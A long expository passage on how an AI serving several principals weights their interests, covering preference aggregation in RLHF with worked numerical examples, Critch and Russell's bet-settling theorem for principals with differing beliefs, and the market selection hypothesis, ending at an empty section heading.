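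Harsanyi's solution gives the members of every group dividends that are equal in weighted utility, and each principal's payoff is the sum of its dividends. In Roth's game with p at ¼ and equal weights, principals 1 and 2 each receive a dividend of ½ from their partnership. A partnership with principal 3 gives each member only ¼, because 3 can't receive more than its partner. These dividends add up to more than the three can achieve together, so each principal's dividend from the group of all three is −⅓. Principals 1 and 2 end up with 5/12 each, and principal 3 with 1/6. This is closer to what one would expect than equal thirds, and as p falls to zero it approaches (½, ½, 0). But principals 1 and 2 would leave this agreement too, because 5/12 is less than the ½ they can each get from their partnership.

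These disagreements matter less in very large groups. Hart reports that in a perfectly competitive economy, where no individual trader has noticeable influence, all value outcomes and all core outcomes are competitive outcomes. Scafuri and Yannelis caution that the proofs for growing economies assume equal treatment of identical traders. When a handful of states or laboratories share an AI, each has noticeable influence, so they would have to test any proposed weights against every possible group of principals. There are seven such groups for three principals and 1,023 for ten.

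## What weights do present methods of training AI apply?

Markets, bargaining rules and coalition tests set weights by design. Training a chatbot on human feedback also determines how much each group of people counts, but usually nobody chooses the weights. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers pool these choices and fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers so that the differences in score predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

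### Eighty raters and twenty

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot not to mention the grant, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly.

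To put numbers on this, suppose 80 well-off raters and 20 poorer ones each compare an answer that mentions the grant with one that doesn't. Reward models usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a rater who values one answer more than another by d chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Let leaving out the grant be worth 1 to each well-off rater and −5 to each poorer one. The well-off raters then choose the answer without the grant 73 percent of the time, and the poorer raters less than 1 percent of the time. The pooled share is

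0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586,

so the reward model scores that answer higher, by ln(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35. But the average rater loses by it, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

The 0.8 and 0.2 in the pooled share are the groups' shares of the feedback, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A group can therefore gain weight just by answering more questions. If each poorer rater answered twice as many as each well-off one, the poorer group would supply a third of the comparisons. The pooled share would fall to 49 percent, and the reward model would favour mentioning the grant.

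Pooling the raters' choices also underweights strong preferences. If leaving out the grant lowered each poorer rater's utility by 100 instead of 5, the pooled share would hardly change, because those raters already choose the answer that includes the grant almost every time. With a loss that large, a weighted sum of the two groups' average utilities would favor leaving out the grant only if the well-off group's weight were above 0.99.

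*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a formula for this discount. When the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the reward model averages the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater chooses a given answer. This weight is largest for raters who are nearly indifferent. For very strong preferences, it falls in inverse proportion to their strength, so a rater's total influence levels off instead of vanishing. This effect is milder than the paper concludes, which is that training ignores the raters with the strongest preferences in the limit.

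The utility units also come from the Bradley–Terry model. It estimates how strong raters' preferences are from how consistently they choose, so careful raters seem to have strong preferences and hurried ones seem almost indifferent.

Later steps can enlarge the majority's advantage. In the usual formula for the final stage of training, a score difference of 0.35 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e raised to the power of 0.35 times a strength setting. At a setting of 10, a chatbot that used to mention the grant half the time would mention it 3 percent of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. In this example, that would turn a 59 percent majority into a unanimous one before training began.

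### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in 2023 that a standard reward model fitted to comparisons from raters with different preferences ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Under the Borda count, the result depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose each rater now always chooses the answer they like better, and developers add a badly written answer about the grant. Well-off raters rank it last, while poorer raters rank it between the good answer about the grant and the answer that omits the grant. The answer that omits the grant wins 80 percent of its comparisons, and the good answer about the grant wins 60 percent. But if the chatbot produces four nearly identical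 versions of the bad answer, the good answer wins 84 percent and comes first, which is the result the poorer raters prefer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, although someone has to decide when two answers count as similar. They also report a more basic failure, which arises because real reward models can't score every answer independently. A model that adds up scores for an answer's features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, and no set of positive priority weights could produce that ranking.

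### How far training can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy that training produces. The best possible distortion is 1. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and a parameter β measures how closely choices follow them.

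Some distortion is unavoidable when each rater makes only one comparison. The grant example shows why if we halve the well-off raters' preference to 0.5. They now choose the answer without the grant 62 percent of the time, and the pooled choices split almost exactly 50–50. With β at 5, this corresponds to utilities of 0.1 for the well-off raters when the chatbot leaves out the grant, and 1 for the poorer raters when it mentions the grant. Mentioning it has an average utility of 0.2, and leaving it out has 0.08. If the answer about the grant were hidden among many answers that left it out, every pair would look like a tie, and no method could find the answer that was 2.5 times as good. In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

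(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 when β is 5.

One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves this bound. It uses no reward model and instead looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in pairwise comparisons. (The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.) RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift, its guaranteed distortion is roughly between β and β² when β is large. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in β, because the reward model may have learned mostly from comparisons with answers that the chatbot can rarely give.

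These are worst cases, and better data can avoid them. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how common each type of rater is. Developers could then maximize any welfare function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses the time raters take to choose as a sign of how much they care, and proves that this can reduce distortion to 1.

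Aouad and colleagues instead change how the reward model learns from single comparisons, so that it is trained only to predict which answer most raters choose, not the size of the majority. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. The proof assumes that individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Preferences about the grant aren't, and the new method would also leave the grant out.

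### Methods that choose weights on purpose

Another approach is to learn a separate reward model for each group and combine them by an explicit rule. Chakraborty and colleagues use *maximin*, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits the models and repeats both steps. During final training, each step improves the chatbot for whichever group is currently worst off, so that group has all the weight for that step.

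One test of maximin training used GPT-2, a small language model, with an 80–20 split in preferences. The majority wanted film reviews with positive sentiment, and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, whereas maximin training produced text that was positive and concise.

In a larger experiment with a model called Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 stood in for the human raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than chance. A chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original Tulu2-7B in 55 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. The maximin chatbot won 57.5 and 60 percent. But the paper describes the maximin training data as evenly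 split between the groups, so the fairer comparison is probably with ordinary RLHF on evenly split data, which won 56 and 52 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, though maximin training also did better for the smaller group on two other datasets. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that maximin training is unstable and takes a lot of compute.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, also learn a reward function for each party, but let the designer combine them by a plain average, by maximin or by the product of the parties' values, as in Nash's bargaining rule. In their example, half of the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons would show no preference among the options. With separate rewards, the product and maximin rules both choose the middle option, which gives each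 party ½. A coin toss between the extremes would give each party the same expected utility, so the middle option's advantage is that it avoids the gamble. Their results are theoretical. With enough data of the right kind, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons per party.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) measure the fraction of all possible policies that each principal likes less than the proposed one. This fraction doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility, so they don't need to compare utilities between principals. Their *max-quantile* rule makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible, and they prove that it can always reach at least 37 percent.

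They simulated five warehouses that an AI could inspect one at a time, with five principals who each cared about a different warehouse. The scales of the principals' rewards differed by up to a factor of 20. The team measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The index was 0.44 when the AI maximized total reward, 0.29 under maximin, and 0.02 under both a version of the Borda count and max-quantile. The comparison somewhat favours the last two rules, because the team computed the index from rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each principal, but applied the first two rules to rewards on their original scales.

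The table below shows how much the choice of rule changes the share of answers that would mention the grant. A mention is worth 5 to each poorer student, and an omission is worth 1 to each well-off student. In the last column, the designer restates the poorer students' utilities in units twice as large, so 5 becomes 2.5.

| Rule | Share mentioning the grant | After the change of units |
|---|---|---|
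| Pooled RLHF, no limit on drift | 0% | 0% |
| Average utility of all 100 students | 100% | 0% |
| Maximin between the groups | 17% | 29% |
| Product of the groups' utilities | 50% | 50% |
| Max-quantile between the groups | 50% | 50% |

Maximin does surprisingly little for the poorer students, because each mention is worth so much to them that one in six makes them as well off as the others. The frontier is a straight line, so, as with the two firms that cared only about money, a single set of weights (5/6 for the well-off group and 1/6 for the poorer one, in the original units) fits every mixture in the table.

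One weakness of the product rule is that adding a constant to the utilities can change the result. Adding 1 to both groups' utilities would raise the share from 50 to 90 percent. Comparisons between answers can't reveal this constant, so Zhong and colleagues fix one in advance and acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy. In bargaining, the disagreement point determines the constant, but raters don't usually tell developers what they would get without the chatbot.

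### Sharing out answers instead of compromising

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that RLHF and Nash learning can give all the weight to a group with barely more than half the raters. They want the chance of each group's favourite answer to reflect the group's size, so the chatbot would ideally mention the grant 20 percent of the time. Their method estimates group sizes from pooled comparisons, but it assumes that raters always choose the answer they like better. With the inconsistent raters in the first example, the pooled choices would suggest that 41 percent wanted to hear about the grant.

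If the chatbot knows something about each user, it may not need to compromise, because it can mention the grant only to poorer students. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy whose answers depend on the groups a user belongs to, even when those groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12, so Nash learning left some group worse off than random choice did. In another test, a language model playing different people rated six written answers, and the new method scored 1.07 and Nash learning 1.36.

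Two states that share a security system can't use this solution when the same decision applies to both. Even for chatbots, someone has to choose the groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to respect a range of preferences must say whose preferences define success.

### What these methods leave out

None of the methods described here gives each principal its own beliefs about the world, or changes a principal's weight according to how well its predictions turn out. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm adjusts its groups' weights during training, but only in response to which answers raters choose. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight. Alamdari and colleagues let subjective beliefs affect a principal's rewards, but assume everyone agrees about how the AI's actions change the world. Kim and colleagues mention "belief-conditioned"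 models as another branch of recent research. An agent that Desai, Critch and Russell tested in a small grid world in 2018 did shift weight between principals with different beliefs.

The omission matters because a rater's choice between two answers can reflect beliefs as well as values. Suppose all the raters want patients to recover, but 80 think a new drug works and 20 think it doesn't. RLHF treats this like the dispute over the grant, and the chatbot learns to recommend the drug. If a trial later shows that the drug is useless, the 20 raters who doubted it gain no weight on the next medical question. The developers can retrain the chatbot on new comparisons, but each group's influence will still depend on how many comparisons it supplies and how consistently it chooses.

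## Why do weights shift when principals disagree about the facts?

Once the trial proved the drug useless, a Pareto-optimal policy would give more weight to the 20 raters who had doubted it. Critch and Russell show why with the robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. As before, each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The cake has not arrived yet, and they disagree about its colour, though neither cares about the colour itself. Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

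If the robot splits the cake, each of them gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By her own beliefs, Alice expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

and by his own beliefs Bob expects 27 too. Both prefer this policy to an even split, although they can't both be right about the chances. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors may have no other use for the answer, but whoever decides the bet needs to know it.

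The bet is worth making only if Alice and Bob disagree enough. If each were 60 percent sure instead of 90, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and they would rather split the cake. They would be indifferent between betting and splitting if each were two-thirds sure.

### Why fixed weights fail

An engineer might build the robot to look at the cake, then maximize a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities, with the same weights whatever colour it sees. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). These scores don't depend on the colour, so the colour can affect the robot's choice only when options tie for the highest score.

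| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives it to Bob | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives it to Alice | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

No row gives both of them 27. The robot could use the colour to break a tie. When Alice's weight is 1/3, for instance, it could split a red cake and give a green one to Bob. Bob would then expect 29, but Alice would expect only 18. She never gets a whole cake at that weight, so she can't expect more than 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

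Fixed weights do work if the robot applies them to whole policies, using the payoffs Alice and Bob expect when they sign. With equal weights, the bet scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27, and the even split scores 20. The bet wins for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11. By the Polytope Lemma, every efficient policy has such weights, even when the principals have different priors.

The engineer's robot goes wrong because it ignores how likely Alice and Bob each thought a red or green cake was. When they signed, Alice expected most of her benefit to come from futures with a red cake, and Bob expected most of his to come from futures with a green one. Promising Alice the whole cake in red futures adds 27 to her expected utility, but promising it in green futures adds only 3. So both gain if Alice trades her share in green futures for Bob's share in red ones, as laboratories A and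 B gained by trading time between ordinary weeks and deadline weeks.

### The theorem

To find out how an efficient AI should act after it has made some observations, Critch and Russell imagine a single decision-maker who is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. Under the first, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. Under the second, it works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. The decision-maker gives the hypotheses probabilities of w₁ and w₂, which are Alice's and Bob's starting weights. Its expected utility from a policy π is then

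w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π],

where E₁ is an expectation by Alice's prior and E₂ is one by Bob's. This is the same weighted sum as before, so an efficient policy for Alice and Bob is an optimal policy for the imaginary decision-maker.

The rest of the proof uses two standard results. By Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy is optimal if, after every possible history, it picks the action with the highest expected utility given that history and the policy's later choices. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after some observations is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability that it gave to those observations. So after a history h, the AI has to choose the action a that maximizes

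w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Here P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's priors gave to the AI's observations, taking its own actions as given. Neither of them therefore gets credit for guessing what the AI would do. If we scale the weights so that they add up to one, principal j's current weight is

wⱼPⱼ(h) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so the robot gives it to Alice.

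The formula applies to any number of principals. Critch proved the result in 2017 using only basic facts about convex sets and linear algebra, and economists who study markets had already derived the same equation.

The weights can move by very different amounts depending on what happens. Suppose laboratories A and B start with equal weights, and A puts the yearly chance of a fire in its data centre at one in a thousand while B puts it at one in fifty. A year without a fire multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.999/0.98, which raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.505. If there is a fire, the ratio is instead multiplied by 0.001/0.02, and A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.048. A would need about 156 years without a fire to regain the weight it loses after one.

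The theorem implies that the AI judges each principal's utility by that principal's own beliefs. If it is deciding whether to spend the laboratories' shared money on sprinklers for A's data centre, it estimates the benefit to A with a fire risk of one in a thousand and the benefit to B with a risk of one in fifty, rather than averaging the two risks. The theorem also implies that weight moves toward the principal whose prior better predicts what the AI observes. Critch finds this second result a little counterintuitive, because a principal who predicts well gains influence over the AI's goals as well as its predictions.

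The AI's objective doesn't change when priority shifts between the principals. The contract fixes w₁ and w₂ at signing, and the AI follows the policy that maximized the weighted sum at that moment. As observations rule out some futures, one principal's expected utility may make up more of the remaining sum than the other's. No one has to amend the contract or reprogram the AI after a fire, because the original policy already covered that case.

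If the principals share a prior, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal and cancel out. The weights then don't change, and the AI maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. The weights also don't change if the principals disagree only about things that don't affect their predictions of what the AI will observe. But in that case, the AI still has to use each principal's own beliefs to calculate that principal's expected utility.

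The blog post *Complete Class* reaches the theorem another way, which helps explain why priority weights behave like probabilities. In statistics, some decision rules cannot be improved in one possible state of the world without doing worse in another. In simple cases, each of these rules is optimal for some set of probabilities over the states. The proof uses a separating line, like the one in the Polytope Lemma. If we replace the states with people, the same proof produces priority weights instead of probabilities. If each person also has beliefs about what the AI will observe, Bayes' rule updates the weights.

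The two hypotheses are only a device for the proof. Critch points out that they tie facts to values in a way that many people would call a mistake, since evidence about the colour of a cake is not evidence about whose wishes should prevail. He also speculates that if a person's mind combined several outlooks in this way, a shift in the outlooks' weights might feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral question.

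### Why both principals would sign

A policy that takes influence away from whoever turns out to be wrong may sound hard to sell, but each principal expects the other to be wrong. In the cake example with equal starting weights, Alice thinks her weight will probably rise to 0.9 but might fall to 0.1. On average she expects

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Bob expects 0.82 for himself as well, although their weights will have to add up to 1.

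Something similar is true whenever principals disagree about what the AI will observe. Write m(o) for the average of the two principals' probabilities for an observation o, weighted by w₁ and w₂. When the AI observes o, Alice's weight is multiplied by P₁(o)/m(o). By her own probabilities, the average of this factor is the sum of P₁(o)²/m(o) over all possible observations, and a little algebra shows that

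Σ P₁(o)²/m(o) = 1 + Σ (P₁(o) − m(o))²/m(o).

The last sum can't be negative, and it is zero only if Alice's forecast matches the average forecast. So she never expects her weight to fall, and if she and Bob disagree, she expects it to rise.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the equivalent result for a person weighing hypotheses: on average, evidence raises the probability of the true hypothesis. They report that none of the many economists and statisticians they asked had known this, although a closely related theorem goes back to Alan Turing. In Turing's version, the expected rise in the logarithm of Alice's weight equals a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Here, this measures how far the average forecast is from Alice's own, which she takes to be the true one, and it is zero when the two agree.

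A principal may expect its weight to fall most of the time and still expect it to rise on average. B thinks that 98 percent of years will pass without a fire, and its weight falls slightly in each of those years. But a fire would raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.952, so B expects its weight after one year to average 0.504. A also expects its own weight to average 0.504, because it expects a small gain almost every year.

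Each principal also thinks it is unlikely to lose most of its weight. If Alice and Bob each start with half the weight, Francetich and Kreps's bound implies that Alice should see at most a 15 percent chance that her weight will be below 1 percent at any chosen later time. The real limit is lower, because her weight falls that far only if Bob's prior gave the observations more than 99 times the probability that hers did. By her own probabilities, this ratio averages at most 1, so the chance that it exceeds 99 is at most 1 in 99.

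The shift in weight works like a bet. Alice and Bob each divide a weight of 0.5 according to their beliefs. Alice puts 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green, and Bob puts 0.05 on red and 0.45 on green. If the cake is red, they split the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on red, so Alice ends up with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1. Critch uses the term *bet-settling* for the way a Pareto optimal policy rewards the principal whose prediction came true, as if the two had bet. A policy is not yet Pareto optimal if the AI could settle another bet that both principals would like to make.

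*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* treats weight as the currency of these bets, but a principal doesn't spend weight as it would spend money. Many shifts also don't change what the AI does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 percent sure of their predictions about the colour, a red cake would move their weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split it. In the original example, the reason for them to sign is that each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. The loser is left with little weight because they were willing to do badly in a case they thought unlikely.

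Critch and Russell expect ordinary contracts between people with different beliefs to settle bets in the same way, usually without anyone saying so. They suggest that making the bets explicit could help negotiators find terms both sides prefer. But Critch doesn't recommend simply building an AI on the formula. He told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that it describes what efficiency requires, and he thinks it could treat people with mistaken beliefs unfairly.

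### Would rational principals still disagree?

The theorem assumes that the principals still disagree when they sign, even though their beliefs are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows what the other believes, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch and Russell call this assumption "critical", because one person's confidence can be evidence to another.

Suppose Alice and Bob both first thought that red and green were equally likely. Alice then saw a smear of red icing on the baker's sleeve, and Bob saw a green smear on the counter. If each smear is nine times as likely with a cake of its own colour, Alice is now 90 percent sure of red and Bob is 90 percent sure of green. They agree to the bet because each expects 27. If they had shared their clues first, the two would have cancelled out, leaving both with a one-half chance of red. The bet would then have been worth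 15 to each of them, less than the 20 from an even split. Following the formula would have given them a bad deal because their disagreement came from private evidence.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they never describe their evidence to each other. If Alice knows that Bob started with the same prior as she did, she can infer from his 90 percent confidence in green that he has seen some evidence.

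*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) cites two results suggesting that people can agree without the endless conversation that common knowledge seems to require. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if the world has finitely many possible states, two people who take turns announcing their estimates will agree after finitely many rounds. Scott Aaronson showed that if they need only agree to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, the number of messages grows no faster than 1/(ε²δ), however complicated the subject is. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of failure, the bound is 1,000 messages times a constant.

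So if honest principals have talked long enough and still disagree, they must have started from different priors. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, suspect that much everyday disagreement comes from less respectable sources, namely from random influences on people's beliefs and from priors on which each person reasons better than everyone else. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds a condition on priors. Someone with a consistent view of where priors come from must believe that their own prior would have been different only if the chances of events had been different, and that variation in other people's priors is unrelated to those chances. Two people who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors can't both believe this, so they must share a prior. If Alice thinks she is an optimist because of her upbringing and Bob is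 a pessimist because of his, she needs some reason to think her upbringing was the better guide.

When Filan raised this line of work, Critch answered that Aumann's assumptions are very far from real life. He said that if the theorem needs a score of 1 for common priors and common knowledge, people might reach 0.3. He thinks genes and culture shaped a person's prior before that person had met many people from elsewhere. He also doubts that people who seem to disagree have common knowledge of what they disagree about. Two people arguing over whether losing privacy to AI systems would leave people distressed might stop before noticing that they mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, people who keep talking always find some confusion or difference in information behind a disagreement that seemed lasting.

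Principals with different priors can go on disagreeing even when they understand each other perfectly, which supports Critch's theorem. But the theorem also assumes common knowledge of beliefs, so the point about common knowledge counts against applying it. If most disagreements involve a hidden misunderstanding, many of the bets an AI would settle are like the one over the icing, and the principals would do better to keep talking before they sign.

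Talking may take too long to settle a disagreement, though. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior unlikely even between two people, and studies how quickly parties without one can reach approximate agreement. For two parties and a single question, his upper bound on the number of messages grows with D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world. Thirty separate yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion states. Two governments could therefore run out of time with many disagreements still open that further discussion might have resolved.

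Critch and Russell acknowledge part of this problem. They say it is enough for the principals to have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the AI can't mediate, and they leave to later work the question of how principals might reach that point. Critch suggests that principals could trade information for weight. Alice might accept a lower starting weight in return for hearing about observations that Bob has made and she hasn't, because better beliefs would help her choose a better policy.

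Another difficulty is that the theorem treats principals as ideal Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Real people also change their minds by thinking, and Critch told Filan that his framework handles this badly. Suppose Alice realizes a week after signing that she had no good reason to be 90 percent sure of red. The robot will still use that figure to adjust her weight when it sees the cake.

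### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small agent in 2018 so they could watch the weights shift. They used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid one square at a time, and gave it two possible goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the lake is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't intend. The team computed the agent's policy in advance by finding good plans for a sample of 331 possible beliefs and using those plans to cover the rest.

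In the first test, principal 1 was right and no move failed. The agent set out toward goal 2 in the top right corner. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1/0.8, or 1.25. By frame 9, after eight successes, the ratio was about six times its starting value. The agent then turned downward and went to goal 1.

Principal 2 lost this bet, but the result didn't refute its beliefs. If the lake is as slippery as Principal 2 thinks, eight moves in a row still succeed about 17 percent of the time. An efficient policy doesn't wait for conclusive evidence, because the AI has to choose a direction before then.

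In the second test, the lake was slippery, and the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had assigned that event zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later observation could restore the weight, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. A principal negotiating over a real system would therefore be unwise to assign any event zero probability. If principal 1 had allowed even a 1 percent chance of failure, and the two had started with equal weights, the slip would have cut its weight to about 0.05. About fourteen successful moves in a row would then have brought it back to half.

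The team also wanted to know when the losing principal would notice, because a principal that expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. At each point along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as the loser believed, and averaged the loser's reward from that point on. In the first test, principal 2 thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when principal 2's expected reward began to fall sharply. In the second test, principal 1 knew after the first slip that the agent would never come to goal 1.

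NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, also published three anonymous reviews of it. All three found the idea interesting, but two considered the experiment too limited. The theory covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, but the agent in the experiment always knew which square it was on, and the grid had very few squares. One reviewer objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent worked out its policy from models it already had rather than learning by trial and error. The experiment shows that an ordinary planning method can produce bet-settling. But the theorem already guarantees that an optimal agent will behave this way, so the experiment adds little evidence that real principals would find such an agent attractive.

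Two of the reviewers doubted that principals could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. In the lake example, each principal only had to give one number, the chance that a move fails. Two countries would need to give probabilities for everything their AI might observe, and any careless estimate would gain or lose them influence under the formula. One of the two reviewers also questioned whether people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often choose a fair arrangement over an efficient one that favours somebody else.

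## Do principals with inaccurate beliefs lose all influence in the long run?

An efficient AI moves weight away from a principal whose predictions fail, but Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't establish whether such a principal eventually loses all weight, or how soon. Since 1950, economists have asked a similar question about whether people with mistaken beliefs eventually lose their money in markets to people with more accurate ones. The claim that they do is called the *market selection hypothesis*. It is true under fairly strict conditions, which an AI with a handful of principals may not meet.

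### From profits to predictions

The hypothesis began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximize profits. Critics objected that managers lacked the information to do this. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that firms which make losses disappear, however their managers reason, and Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this kind of natural selection justified the assumption. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the prize in a race "goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

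In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors. Cootner reasoned that investors who forecast prices better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would affect prices more and move them closer to true values.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley tested this argument in a formal model in 1992. They found that if all traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of next period's wealth wins, which is different from maximizing expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Staking everything on heads each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the first tail leaves the gambler with nothing. The logarithmic rule, known as the Kelly rule, is to stake a fifth of one's wealth on heads each time.

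If nobody follows the Kelly rule, the most accurate forecasters may not be the ones who prosper. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that when traders choose how much to save, those who predict accurately take the wealth of equally patient traders who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation. The result applies to a *complete* market, where people can bet on anything that might happen, only because such a market produces an efficient allocation. It therefore also covers an AI that divides resources efficiently without any market.

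### The formula in economics

Blume and Easley study traders who divide a single good over time. They find the efficient allocations as Critch and Russell do, by maximizing a weighted sum of expected utilities. Their conference draft *The Market Organism* (2006) gives the condition for a maximum. After a history h that has lasted t periods, it amounts to

λᵢ βᵢᵗ pᵢ(h) uᵢ′(cᵢ) = η(h).

Here λᵢ is trader i's welfare weight, and pᵢ(h) is the probability the trader's prior gave to history h. The discount factor βᵢ measures patience. At 0.96, a benefit next period counts for 96 percent of the same benefit now. The term uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the utility of a little more consumption, and η(h) is the same for every trader. The product λᵢpᵢ(h) is the AI's shifting priority weight, before we scale the weights to add up to one. Critch's version, published eleven years later, is more general because an AI's actions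 can change what happens next, whereas these traders only divide what arrives.

The condition is simplest when utility is the logarithm of consumption and all traders are equally patient. Each trader's share of the good then equals its current weight. In a market, wealth follows the same rule, because each trader divides its savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities.

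Suppose two traders have equal wealth, and one thinks the chance of rain is 70 percent while the other thinks it is 50 percent. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains will cost 0.6, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If it rains, the first trader's share of the wealth rises to 0.5 × 0.7/0.6, or about 58 percent. A statistician who considers the two forecasts equally likely to be right would also put the chance of rain at 60 percent, and after seeing rain would give the first forecast a probability of about 58 percent. Wealth shares therefore change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities do, and prices equal the Bayesian's predictions.

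### How fast weight moves

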